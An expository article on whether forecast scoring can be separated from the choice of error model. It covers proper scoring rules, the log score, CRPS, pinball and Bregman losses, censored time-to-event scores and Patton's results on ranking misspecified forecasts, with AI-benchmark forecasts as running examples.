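# Whether forecast scoring can be separated from the choice of error model

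## What a forecast score and an error model are

A forecast score turns a prediction and its outcome into a single number, so that people can judge the prediction and compare it with others. Weather services, economists and organisers of forecasting contests all use scores. An error model is a probability distribution for the gap between a prediction and the outcome. It describes how likely errors of each size and direction are. Many common scores have no error model in their formula, but a scorer who picks one of these may still be choosing an error model implicitly.

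Suppose Ruth and Omar each predict the best score that any AI system will reach by the end of next year on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems marked as the percentage solved. (Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* includes a question like this about the best performance by the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems.) Ruth predicts 40%, Omar predicts 65%, and the best system solves 50%. Ruth missed by 10 points and Omar by 15, so Ruth did better by that measure. But suppose they had also said how sure they were, and Ruth had given about one chance in eighty to a miss at least as large as hers, while Omar had given about one chance in three to a miss at least as large as his. Anyone judging who did better must then decide whether to count these probabilities, and how much.

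### Forecasts, likelihood and misspecification

Ruth's "40" is a point forecast, which is a single number. A quantile forecast gives a few percentiles. Omar might give 46, 65 and 84 as his 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, meaning that he sees one chance in ten of an outcome below 46 and one in ten above 84. A distribution forecast gives a probability to every possible outcome. In the calculations below, Ruth's distribution is normal (a bell curve) with mean 40 and standard deviation 4, and Omar's is normal with mean 65 and standard deviation 15. These numbers are invented, but Omar's match the percentiles above.

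The best point forecast depends on how errors are penalized. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulates a volatile asset price whose true distribution on each day is known, and works out the best single number to report. If the penalty is the squared miss, the best number is the mean of the distribution. If the penalty is the absolute miss, it is the median, which in this simulation is 0.455 times the mean. If the penalty is the miss as a fraction of the forecast, the best number here is 2.366 times the mean. Someone who hears only the number cannot tell which of the three it is. Gneiting recommends telling forecasters the penalty in advance or asking them for a named feature of the distribution, such as the mean or a particular percentile.

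The likelihood of an outcome under a model is the probability that the model gave to what happened. For a quantity that can take any value on a scale, the likelihood is a probability density, which is the probability per unit of the scale. Ruth's distribution has a density of about 0.4% per percentage point at 50, and Omar's has about 1.6%, so the outcome was 3.7 times as likely under Omar's.

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that produces the data. Omar's normal distribution is mildly misspecified because it puts about 1% of its probability above 100%, the highest possible benchmark score. He could shrink that 1% by changing the mean or the standard deviation, but every normal distribution puts some probability above the limit. A badly estimated model, by contrast, can be fixed with better parameter values.

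### The formulas

Write y for the outcome and x for a point forecast. For every score below except the log score, lower is better.

Squared error and absolute error need only the point forecast:

squared error = (y − x)²

absolute error = |y − x|

Ruth's absolute error is 10 and Omar's is 15; their squared errors are 100 and 225. Omar's miss is 1.5 times Ruth's, but squaring makes his penalty 2.25 times hers. Both measures are widely used. Gneiting counts 32 papers in the 2008 volume of the *International Journal of Forecasting* that compared forecasts by an average score. Of these, 21 used squared error and 10 used absolute error, including some that used both.

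The pinball score, or quantile score, applies to a forecast r of the percentile at level α, where α is 0.9 for the 90th percentile:

pinball score = α(y − r) if y is above r, and (1 − α)(r − y) if y is below r

Ruth's 90th percentile was about 45, so her penalty is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, while Omar's was 84, so his is 0.1 × 34 = 3.4. At this level, the penalty per point is nine times as large when the outcome is above the forecast as when it is below. A forecaster therefore does best to set r where the chance of a higher outcome is one in ten, which is the 90th percentile. For several percentiles, the scorer adds up the penalties. Over the 10th, 50th and 90th, Ruth's total is 11.0 and Omar's is 11.3.

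The Brier score is for questions with a yes or no answer. With p the stated probability of "yes", and z equal to 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no,

Brier score = (p − z)²

Ruth's distribution gives an 11% chance that the best system will reach 45%, and Omar's gives 91%. The best system does reach 45%, so Ruth scores 0.79 and Omar 0.01. The meteorologist Glenn Brier, who introduced the score, summed over all possible answers, which doubles the score for a yes/no question and gives a range from 0 to 2. Figures from older papers may be on that scale.

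The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability, or the density f, that the forecast gave to the outcome:

log score = ln f(y)

Ruth scores −5.43 and Omar −4.13, so Omar leads by 1.30 nats, where one nat is a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. Here higher is better. Many authors put a minus sign in front of the log score so that lower is better, as with the other penalties. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, find both conventions in use and follow the one with the minus sign. They also point out that choosing a model's parameters to give the best log score is maximum likelihood, the most popular method of fitting a distribution to data. A change of units, say from percentages to fractions, shifts everyone's log score by the same amount, so the differences stay the same. A forecaster who gave the outcome no probability scores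 minus infinity, and their average stays at minus infinity however well they forecast later.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, compares the whole distribution with the outcome. Let F(t) be the probability that the forecast gave to an outcome of t or less, and let 1{t ≥ y} be a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual outcome. Then

CRPS = ∫ [F(t) − 1{t ≥ y}]² dt

The integrand is the Brier score for the question "will the outcome be t or less?", and the integral adds it up over every threshold t. For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give a closed form, which with the sign turned so that lower is better reads

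CRPS = σ [ u(2Φ(u) − 1) + 2φ(u) − 1/√π ], with u = (y − μ)/σ,

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. Ruth scores 7.8 and Omar 9.0. On the same two distributions and the same outcome, then, Omar wins by the log score and Ruth by CRPS.

The log score depends only on the density at the outcome, whereas CRPS also depends on how far the rest of the probability lies from it. A page on the forum LessWrong illustrates this with two forecasts of the goals in a football match. Both give the same probability to the actual number of goals, so they get the same log score, but one puts a good deal of weight on numbers far from the result and does worse on CRPS. In the benchmark case, most of Ruth's probability lies within 15 points of the outcome, which improves her CRPS even though her density at 50 itself is low.

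### Proper scoring rules

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to hedge, which he called "playing the system". Such a score is now called a proper scoring rule. Its expected value, under the forecaster's own beliefs, is best when the forecaster reports the distribution they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score, the log score and CRPS are strictly proper (for CRPS, among distributions with a finite mean). Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, explains that squared error is proper but not strictly proper, because any distribution with the right mean minimises its expected value.

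A yes/no question is enough to show how properness can fail. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of "yes" is q and reports p. With probability q the Brier score will be (1 − p)², and otherwise it will be p². The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the term before it is smallest at p = q. Honesty is the unique best policy. Now let the penalty be the absolute error on the probability, |p − z|. Its expected value is

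q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + p(1 − 2q),

a straight line in p. If q is above one half the line slopes downwards and the best report is 1, and if q is below one half the best report is 0. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and 0.30 for claiming certainty. Under the Brier score the same two reports have expected penalties of 0.21 and 0.30, and honesty wins.

This is not an objection to using absolute error for numerical point forecasts, where the median minimizes the expected error. But on a yes/no question the outcome is always 0 or 1, so the median is also 0 or 1 (unless q is exactly one half).

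Brier's own example follows the same pattern with data. It rained on 3 of 10 occasions. A forecaster who cannot tell one day from another, and states the same probability every time, gets the best possible Brier score by stating 30%. That score is 0.42 on Brier's doubled scale, compared with 0.44 for a constant 20%. Under absolute error, the same forecaster would do best by stating 0% every time.

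Improper scores can look reasonable. One early attempt to account for uncertainty added the forecast's variance to its squared error, as a penalty for vagueness. Lindgren shows that forecasters do best under this score by reporting the right mean and a variance of zero. The linear score, also improper, is the forecast density at the outcome instead of its logarithm; on a yes/no question this amounts to one minus the absolute error on the probability. Gneiting and Raftery tried it on 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each made up of five runs of a weather model. They centred a normal distribution on the average of the five runs and set its standard deviation to a multiple of the spread among them. The errors were on average about 1.55 times that spread, so a sensible multiple is well above 1. The log score was best at a multiple of 2.41 and CRPS at 1.62. The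 linear score was best at 0.05, which makes the forecast nearly certain.

The log score and CRPS gave different multiples, 2.41 and 1.62, which suggests that the error model is misspecified. If a normal distribution with some fixed multiple were correct, optimizing any strictly proper score would recover that multiple, given enough data.

### Three places where an error model can enter

An error model is most visible in the forecaster's own distribution. When Ruth attaches a standard deviation of 4 to her 40, she is stating an error model for her central guess, and the log score or CRPS then tests the guess and the error model together. Lindgren's worked example shows roughly how much a poor error model can worsen a score. He simulates data in which both the average and the scatter change with a third variable, fits several models to 20 observations, and tests them on 2,000 new ones, many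 of them outside the range of the original 20. One model has a sloping average but assumes constant scatter, so it is misspecified. Another allows both to vary. Their mean squared errors on the new data are close, at 7.4 and 7.0, compared with 6.7 for the true model. The difference is much larger on a score that also depends on the stated spread. When that score is converted to the log score for normal forecasts, the constant-scatter model falls about 1.9 nats per observation short of the true model, and the more flexible model about 0.2.

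The scorer can also supply the error model. If Ruth and Omar had given only the point forecasts 40 and 65, neither would have a density at 50, and the log score would be undefined. To use the log score, the scorer would have to convert the points into distributions, for instance by putting a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 around each. Ruth then leads by 0.63 nats, whereas Omar led by 1.30 nats with the forecasters' own spreads. Ruth's lead is 2.5 nats with a standard deviation of 5 and 0.16 with a standard deviation of 20. With a normal shape and a common spread, the lead depends only on that spread and the two squared errors. A fixed error model is one whose shape and spread the scorer sets in advance and applies to every forecaster.

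Quantile forecasts leave the scorer with fewer assumptions to make, but not none. The 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles do not determine how probability is distributed between them, or how the fifth of it that lies outside them is distributed, which determines the log score of a surprising outcome. Some scores require no conversion. The pinball score uses percentiles directly, and CRPS reduces to the absolute error for a point forecast, as Gneiting and Raftery note, so a scorer can compare Ruth's 40 directly with Omar's full distribution. But the formula then treats the 40 as certain, which gives Ruth a CRPS of 10, compared with 7.8 under the spread she actually had in mind.

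The remaining place is the measurement of the outcome. A reported benchmark result is often only an estimate of what a system can do. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), for example, tracked the best result on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. Its figure for OpenAI's o4-mini covered five of the seven tasks, and AI Digest staff had read it off a graph by eye. Suppose the 50% in Ruth and Omar's case has a measurement error with a standard deviation of 3 points, roughly what chance alone would produce on a test of 280 problems. If both were predicting the system's underlying ability, the scorer should widen both distributions before comparing them with the reported figure. Ruth's standard deviation then rises from 4 to 5 and Omar's from 15 to 15.3, which reduces Omar's lead in log score from 1.30 nats to 0.40. If the question had been about the reported figure itself, the forecasters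 should have included the measurement error in their distributions, and the scorer would have had no reason to widen them.

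## The view that a score needs no error model

On this view, the forecaster should state how far the outcome may stray from the central guess. Omar gives a standard deviation of 15 with his 65, or draws any other distribution he likes, and the scorer puts that distribution and the outcome into a fixed formula. If the formula is a strictly proper scoring rule, Omar does best on average by reporting whatever distribution he believes. A scorer who added an error model would replace Omar's stated uncertainty with a guess about it.

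The definition of properness supports this view. Gneiting and Raftery define it relative to a class of distributions, any of which may be the true one. For the log score, the class can contain every distribution that has a density, and for CRPS, every distribution with a finite mean. These classes include skewed, two-humped and many heavy-tailed distributions, and the scorer need not know which distribution is true.

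### What a wrong forecast costs

The expected cost of a wrong forecast has a simple form under both scores. Let F be the forecast, with density f, and let G be the true distribution, with density g. Take the log score with a minus sign, so that lower is better. Someone who reports F has an expected penalty of −∫ g(y) ln f(y) dy, and someone who reports G has −∫ g(y) ln g(y) dy. Subtracting,

expected log-score loss = ∫ g(y) ln[g(y)/f(y)] dy

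This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative. The logarithm of any positive number u is at most u − 1, so −ln(f/g) is at least 1 − f/g. The average of −ln(f/g) over G is therefore at least 1 − ∫ f(y) dy, where the integral covers the region where g is positive. That integral is at most 1, so the average is zero or more. The loss is zero only if F and G are the same.

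For CRPS, fix a threshold t and consider the question "will the outcome be t or less?". The true probability of "yes" is G(t) and the forecast probability is F(t). By the earlier calculation for the Brier score, the expected penalty on this question is [F(t) − G(t)]² + G(t)[1 − G(t)]. Integrating over every threshold,

expected CRPS = ∫ [F(t) − G(t)]² dt + ∫ G(t)[1 − G(t)] dt

The last integral does not depend on the forecast. It is the expected CRPS of someone who reports G, so reporting F instead increases the expected CRPS by ∫ [F(t) − G(t)]² dt.

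Neither derivation uses the shape of G. Suppose that next year's best benchmark score depends on whether one new training method works. The result will be near 40% if the method fails and near 80% if it works, with equal chances and a standard deviation of 2 points around each. A forecaster who reports this distribution has an expected CRPS of 10.6. One who reports a single normal distribution with mean 60 and standard deviation 20 has an expected CRPS of 12.1. The wrong shape worsens the expected CRPS by 1.5 points and the expected log score by 1.6 nats. The scorer applies the same formulas to both forecasts and doesn't need to know that the true distribution has two peaks.

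In practice nobody knows G, so nobody can compute either loss. But if two forecasters answer the same questions, the part that depends only on G is the same for both, and it drops out when the scorer subtracts one average score from the other. The difference estimates how much further one forecaster is from the truth than the other. If they answer different questions, this part does not cancel, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that such comparisons mix up skill with how predictable the questions were. Meteorologists often correct for this by rescaling each average against the score of a reference forecast, such as one based on the historical record, but the rescaled scores are generally improper.

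The scorer still has to choose among the proper scores. Someone who holds this view can answer that the choice depends on which decisions matter, not on how errors are distributed. For yes/no questions, the statistician Mark Schervish made this exact in a theorem that Gneiting and Raftery restate. In the theorem, many users must decide whether to take precautions against an event. A user with threshold q acts if the forecast probability is above q. This user loses q by acting needlessly and 1 − q by failing to act when the event happens. Under mild conditions, every proper score is a weighted total of such users' losses, with some weight on each threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score puts a weight of 1/[q(1 − q)] on threshold q, so a user who acts at 1% counts about 25 times as much as one who acts at 50%.

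### The prequential principle

In 1984 the British statistician Philip Dawid proposed the prequential principle, named from "predictive" and "sequential". Under this principle, an assessment of a forecaster should depend only on the forecasts issued and the outcomes that followed. The forecaster's method is irrelevant, and so is what the forecaster would have said if events had gone differently. If one person fits a regression with normal errors and another draws a curve by hand, they should get the same score as long as they issue the same distributions for the same events.

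An average log score or CRPS satisfies the principle, but a score that relies on a spread the scorer chose is harder to reconcile with it. When the scorer put normal distributions with the same standard deviation around Ruth's and Omar's point forecasts, the size of Ruth's lead depended on that standard deviation, which neither of them had stated.

The two identities refer to a single true distribution G, but the argument still holds when G changes because questions differ or the world changes between them, since it applies to one question at a time. On each question, the correct distribution given what was knowable at the time has the lowest expected penalty, so forecasting the correct distribution on every question also gives the lowest expected total. Waghmare and Ziegel cite recent work that justifies comparing average scores without assuming a stable process behind the forecasts and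 outcomes.

### Point forecasts

Gneiting advises scorers to ask forecasters for a named feature of their distribution, such as the median. A scorer can then evaluate point forecasts without putting an error distribution around them, as long as the penalty is consistent for that feature. A penalty S(x, y), for forecast x and outcome y, is consistent for a feature if reporting the feature's true value minimizes the expected penalty for every distribution in the class. It is strictly consistent if no other report achieves that minimum. Consistency is the counterpart of properness for point forecasts, and Gneiting proves that any consistent penalty becomes a proper scoring rule when the scorer applies it to the named feature of a full forecast distribution.

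For the mean, squared error works because

E(x − Y)² = (x − mean of Y)² + variance of Y

for any distribution with a finite variance. For the median, absolute error works because moving x up by a small amount increases the miss on outcomes below x and reduces it on outcomes above x. The expected miss is therefore smallest where half the probability lies on each side. Symmetry and normality play no part in either argument.

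People often take squared error as a sign that the scorer has assumed normal errors. Gneiting's results provide a reply. Under some technical conditions, the consistent penalties for the mean are exactly those of the form

S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

where φ is a convex function and φ′ is its slope. Choosing φ(x) = x² gives squared error. For positive quantities, choosing φ(x) = −ln x gives y/x − ln(y/x) − 1, which depends only on the ratio of outcome to forecast. These two penalties treat large misses very differently, yet the mean minimizes both. The percentiles have a family of their own: a scorer can apply any increasing transformation, such as the logarithm, to the forecast and the outcome before computing the pinball score, and the same percentile remains the best report.

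Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset price shows what happens when the penalty does not match the feature of the distribution that forecasters are asked to report. A statistician knows the true distribution each day and reports its mean, while an optimist always says 5 and a pessimist always says 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician has the lowest mean squared error, at 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist has a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 to 0.97, and the optimist does best when the error is measured as a fraction of the forecast. The statistician loses on absolute error because the median, not the mean, minimizes its expected value. A forecaster with the same knowledge who reports the median has an absolute error of 0.86, lower than all three. Matching the report to the penalty solved the problem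 without requiring an error model from the scorer.

Some features of a distribution have no strictly consistent penalty. Gneiting's necessary condition for having one is that if two distributions share a value of the feature, every mixture of them must share it too. The standard deviation does not meet this condition. A forecast that puts all its probability on 40 and one that puts it all on 60 both have a standard deviation of zero, but an even mixture of them has a standard deviation of 10. A scorer therefore cannot test a stated standard deviation by itself, but can test it together with a stated mean.

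### Noisy outcomes and events that have not happened

The outcome has so far been a known number, but if it is measured with error, the scorer does need an error distribution of a kind. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, examine a version of CRPS in which the scorer replaces the step at the reported outcome with a smooth curve for the measurement error. This version is improper. If the curve has a standard deviation of 3 and the forecaster believes that the reported figure will follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4, the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting a standard deviation of 5. Brehmer and Gneiting suggest adding the noise to the forecast and then using ordinary CRPS, which is how the scorer widened Ruth's and Omar's distributions earlier. They also regard noisy outcomes as an unsolved problem in forecast evaluation. The error distribution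 here describes the measuring instrument, so a defender of separation can accept it without modelling the forecasters' mistakes.

A harder case is an outcome that nobody knows yet. Many forecasts of AI progress give a year by which something will happen, and people want to score them before it does. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, work out which scores remain valid when the scorer stops observing at a fixed time τ. For each event, the scorer knows either the time t at which it happened or only that it had not happened by τ, a situation statisticians call right-censoring.

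Their solution is to treat everything after τ as one outcome, "not yet", in both the forecast and the record. CRPS then becomes

∫ [F(s) − 1{s ≥ t}]² ds, taken from 0 to τ only

and the log score becomes −ln f(t) if the event has happened and −ln[1 − F(τ)] if it has not. Both are strictly proper for the part of the forecast before the cut-off, again without any assumption about the shape of G. They also allow for events that may never happen, since "never" counts as "not yet".

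Two scores that look reasonable reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Under ordinary CRPS applied only to events that have already happened, forecasters do best by reporting their distribution conditional on the event happening before the cut-off τ. Survival-CRPS uses the full CRPS for events that have happened and the integral of F(s)² up to τ for the rest. The full CRPS penalises probability placed after τ, but nothing after τ counts for an event that has not happened, so a forecaster does best to move all the later probability to just after τ. Someone who sees a 40% chance of an event by 2030, and spreads the other 60% over the following decades, would improve their expected survival-CRPS by claiming that it will almost certainly happen by early 2031.

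Taggart and colleagues tested the scores on 10,000 simulated products, each of which fails after a time made up of three random parts that average 3, 2 and 1 months. The best forecaster knows the first two parts for each product and the correct distribution of the third. Two others have the same information but expect the third part to average half a month (too early) or three months (too late). A partly informed forecaster knows only the first part, and an uninformed one knows only the overall distribution. Lower scores are better:

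| Score and cut-off | Best | Too early | Too late | Partly informed | Uninformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS on failures only, 4 months (improper) | 0.315 | 0.237 | 1.127 | 0.841 | 1.749 |
| Survival-CRPS, 2 months (improper) | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.059 |
| Censored CRPS, 6 months | 0.232 | 0.275 | 0.380 | 0.440 | 0.627 |
| Censored CRPS, 12 months | 0.479 | 0.558 | 0.943 | 0.920 | 1.339 |
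| Censored log score, 6 months | 0.546 | 0.711 | 0.786 | 1.140 | 1.475 |
| Censored log score, 12 months | 0.969 | 1.260 | 1.397 | 1.827 | 2.243 |

The forecaster who expects failures too early ranks first under both improper scores. For AI timelines, such a score would favour people who predict early dates, because the events that have happened by the cut-off are disproportionately the early ones.

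Percentile forecasts can also be scored with a cut-off. The scorer moves any forecast or outcome later than the cut-off τ back to τ and computes the pinball score as usual. Suppose Omar gives 2028, 2035 and 2060 as his 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for an event that has not happened by the cut-off in 2030. The scorer treats 2035, 2060 and the outcome all as 2030, so Omar's total penalty is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, all from his 10th percentile. He would have got the same score with 2045 and 2200 as his later percentiles.

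A forecast of the mean cannot be scored properly from censored data. Two distributions with different means can agree up to the cut-off and differ only after it, so they produce identical censored data. No penalty computed from that data can be smallest at the right mean for both. A forecaster who wants to be scored early should therefore give a median year rather than a mean.

Taggart and colleagues also compared two flood forecasting systems at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology. One produces 12 possible river levels for each hour of the next seven days, and the other produces 32. For more than 81% of the 665 times when the Bureau issued forecasts, the river did not pass the minor flood level within seven days. The first system still had the better censored CRPS, at 3.29 hours to 3.74, with a p-value of 0.03. The researchers computed the score directly from the predicted times, without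 fitting a distribution to them.

### What properness leaves open

The guarantee behind all these scores concerns expected values, so a small sample can easily favour the wrong forecaster. Suppose that the errors are normal, and that one forecaster states the correct standard deviation while another overstates it by a quarter. The second loses 0.043 nats per question on average, but has about a 27% chance of the better log score on a single question and about a 26% chance over ten independent questions. The correct forecaster's expected lead reaches two standard errors only after roughly 140 questions. In the flood comparison, when Taggart and colleagues scored only the interquartile ranges, the 12-member system was again ahead, at 3.77 hours to 4.01, but the p-value was 0.17.

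More data does not settle how to rank two forecasters who are both imperfect. Under a proper score, a forecaster who has extra information and makes the best use of it has a better expected score than one who makes the best use of less, but there is no general ranking when one forecaster knows more and uses it badly. In the simulation, the forecaster who expects failures too late knows two of the three parts, and the partly informed one knows a single part but describes the rest correctly. Censored CRPS ranks the first forecaster higher with a cut-off of 6 months and the second higher with a cut-off of 12. Both rankings are correct because they average over different decisions. The first forecaster's probabilities are more useful to someone choosing whether to replace a product within about six months, and the second's are more useful to someone with a longer horizon. The scores can also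 disagree at the same cut-off, and Waghmare and Ziegel, citing the econometrician Andrew Patton, note that proper scores may rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data. The only solution they see is to choose the score with the application in mind.

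## The view that every score contains an error model

On this view, a scorer who adds up squared or absolute errors has already chosen an error model, because each penalty is the negative logarithm of a particular probability distribution. Hodson (2022) takes this position in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, arguing that squared error is best for normal errors and absolute error for Laplace errors, that neither is better in general, and that scorers should pick the one that matches the errors they expect.

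### How a penalty becomes a distribution

Suppose that the outcome y is normally distributed around the forecast x with standard deviation σ. Taking minus the logarithm of the density gives

−ln f(y) = (y − x)²/(2σ²) + ln(σ√(2π))

If the scorer uses the same σ for everyone, the last term is the same for everyone. If the misses on different questions are also independent, their probabilities multiply and the logarithms add. The forecasts with the lowest total squared error then give the outcomes the highest likelihood. The choice of σ affects the size of the lead but not who is ahead.

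The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at the forecast and falls off exponentially on both sides. If b is the average absolute miss,

−ln f(y) = |y − x|/b + ln(2b)

so absolute error ranks forecasters by their likelihood under Laplace errors.

For quantities that grow by multiplication, scorers often use squared error on logarithms, (ln y − ln x)². A forecast of 100 then gets the same penalty whether the outcome is 50 or 200. The matching assumption is that ln y is normal around ln x, which makes y lognormal with median x. Converting the density from the logarithmic scale to the original one requires dividing it by y, so

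−ln f(y) = (ln y − ln x)²/(2σ²) + ln y + ln(σ√(2π))

The extra ln y term depends only on the outcome, so it cancels when the scorer compares two forecasters under the lognormal error model, but not when the scorer compares that model with a normal one.

Banerjee, Merugu and colleagues (2005), in *Clustering with Bregman Divergences*, prove a more general link. It concerns the consistent penalties for the mean, S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x) with φ convex, which are known as Bregman losses. On the other side of the link are exponential families, which are sets of distributions with densities of the form

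f(y) = exp[θy − ψ(θ)] p₀(y)

Here θ is a parameter that determines the mean, ψ(θ) makes the total probability equal to one, and p₀ does not depend on θ. Let x be the mean, and let φ be the convex function that satisfies θ = φ′(x) and ψ(θ) = θx − φ(x). Then

θy − ψ(θ) = φ(x) + φ′(x)(y − x) = φ(y) − S(x, y)

The log-likelihood is therefore −S(x, y) plus terms that depend only on y, so maximizing it over x is the same as minimizing the Bregman loss. The table lists some Bregman losses with their distributions, and three penalties that correspond to a distribution but are not Bregman losses.

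| Penalty | Distribution of the outcome | Bregman loss? |
|---|---|---|
| (y − x)² | Normal with mean x and fixed spread | Yes |
| y/x − ln(y/x) − 1 | Exponential with mean x | Yes |
| y ln(y/x) − (y − x) | Poisson (for counts) with mean x | Yes |
| \|y − x\| | Laplace with median x | No |
| (ln y − ln x)² | Lognormal with median x | No |
| Pinball score at level α | Lopsided Laplace with x as its percentile at level α | No |

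Not every Bregman loss has a matching distribution. Banerjee and colleagues prove a one-to-one match only for a subset they call regular. For example, φ(x) = x⁴ gives the penalty y⁴ − x⁴ − 4x³(y − x). The corresponding ψ(θ) is proportional to |θ|^(4/3), which has no second derivative at zero, whereas the ψ of a regular exponential family has derivatives of every order. The scorer could still rescale exp(−S) so that the total probability is one, but the scaling factor would depend on the forecast, so the likelihood and the penalty could rank forecasters differently. The claim that every score contains an error model is therefore too strong, although it holds for the scores that people use most on point forecasts.

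### One large miss

Suppose that two forecasters, A and B, answer the same five questions. A misses each by 0.5. B misses four by 0.1 and one by 1.5. Their total squared errors are

A: 5 × 0.5² = 1.25
B: 4 × 0.1² + 1.5² = 2.29

so A wins. Their total absolute errors are 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 for A and 4 × 0.1 + 1.5 = 1.9 for B, so B wins.

The scorer might instead use a Student-t distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal but gives more probability to large misses. With 3 degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.3, the penalty for a miss of e, leaving out a constant that both forecasters share, is

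2 ln[1 + e²/(3 × 0.3²)] = 2 ln(1 + e²/0.27)

A miss of 0.1 adds 0.07 nats to the loss, a miss of 0.5 adds 1.31 and a miss of 1.5 adds 4.47. A's total is about 6.55 nats and B's is about 4.76, so B again has the better score.

How surprising B's large miss is depends on the score. Under squared error it counts as much as nine misses of 0.5, under absolute error as much as three, and under the Student-t penalty as much as 3.4. B loses on squared error if the miss exceeds 1.1, on absolute error if it exceeds 2.1, and on the Student-t penalty if it exceeds 2.4. The corresponding error models also give such a miss different probabilities. A miss of 1.5 or more happens about once in 370 questions if the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, once in 65 under the Student-t distribution, and once in 20 if the errors are Laplace with an average size of 0.5.

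This dispute dates back to at least 1920. Hodson recounts that the statistician Ronald Fisher published a paper that year showing that squared error was theoretically optimal for normal errors. Fisher let the astronomer Arthur Eddington add in a footnote that absolute error often did better in practice because real observations usually include some outliers.

Hodson also warns that a metric that does not fit the error distribution will bias any inference. This is too strong for estimating a mean, since the mean minimizes expected squared error whatever the shape of the distribution. Assuming the wrong shape usually means that more data is needed for the same precision. If errors are Laplace, estimating their center with the average takes about twice as many observations as using the median.

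One way to choose the error model is to fit several to past errors and see which makes those errors most likely. Hodson, Over and colleagues (2022), in *How to select an objective function using information theory*, did this for a simple model of river flow, which scales the flow at the nearest gauge by the ratio of the two drainage areas. They kept the predictions fixed, turned ten penalties into error distributions, and fitted each to about 14 million daily observations from 1,385 gauges in the United States. They measured the fit in bits per observation, where lower is better and a difference of one bit is a likelihood ratio of 2. Squared error scored 11.62 bits, absolute error 9.49, and squared error on logarithms 7.47. The best of the ten, at 6.95, was absolute error on logarithms with a separate probability for days with no flow. The 4.15-bit gap between squared error on the original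 scale and on logarithms means that the lognormal error model made a typical observation about 18 times as likely as the normal one did.

Choosing between a normal and a Laplace distribution is easy with millions of observations, but A and B have only ten misses between them. When the scorer fits one common distribution to all ten, the best Laplace makes them only 1.3 times as likely as the best normal, which is very weak evidence for the Laplace. Yet the choice determines which forecaster wins. The scorer could also give each forecaster whichever distribution fits their misses better, with its best-fitting spread. A would then get a normal distribution and B a Laplace, and their scores would be within 0.002 nats of each other.

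### When all consistent scores agree

If all consistent scores ranked forecasters alike, the error model behind a score would not affect who wins. Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, proves that they do agree, given enough data, under three conditions:

- One forecaster knows everything that the other knows, and something useful besides.
- Neither forecaster's model contains estimation error, which is the error from fitting parameters to limited data.
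- Both models are correctly specified, given what each forecaster knows.

For forecasts of the mean, the reason is short. A forecaster who meets the last two conditions reports the true mean x given what they know. Their misses then average zero at every value of x, so the term φ′(x)(y − x) also averages zero, and the expected Bregman loss is

E φ(y) − E φ(x)

The first term is the same for both forecasters. The less informed forecaster's x is an average of the values that the better informed one would report in different circumstances. Since φ is convex, its value at an average is never more than the average of its values. E φ(x) is therefore at least as large for the better informed forecaster, so their expected loss is no higher for any convex φ. Patton proves similar results for percentiles, and for full distributions under any proper scoring rule.

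If any of the conditions fails, the ranking can depend on the score. Patton gives an example for each condition, using Bregman losses with an adjustable parameter. The loss is squared error when the parameter is zero and gives more weight to errors at low values when it is negative.

To illustrate misspecification, he takes a series in which each value depends on the previous five. One forecaster repeats the latest value and another averages the latest two, so both models are wrong. Repeating the latest value does better when the score's parameter is near zero, where the score is close to squared error, and averaging does better when the parameter is further from zero.

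To show the effect of estimation error, he compares two models fitted to the last 36 observations of the same series. One uses five past values, which is the correct form, and the other uses two, so the correct model has three more parameters to estimate. The correct model scores better when the scoring function is close to squared error, but worse once the scoring function's parameter is more than about 0.4 from zero in either direction.

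In the example where the forecasters have different information, both use what they know perfectly. The outcome is the sum of a local effect (+1 or −1 with equal chances), a crisis effect (−5 with a chance of 5%, otherwise 0) and normal noise with a variance of 1. One forecaster sees only the local effect and has an expected squared error of 2.19. The other sees only whether there is a crisis and has an expected squared error of 2.00. The crisis forecaster also scores better when the loss gives more weight to low values, where the crises are, but the local forecaster scores better when it gives enough weight to high values.

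The same is true of forecasts of full distributions. Patton simulated daily stock returns with a long left tail and compared two forecasts using two proper versions of CRPS. One forecast was a normal distribution with the variance of the past 100 days' returns, and the other was the set of those returns. The normal forecast has the wrong shape, but it won under the version that weighted both tails equally. The set of past returns won under the version that gave most of the weight to the left tail.

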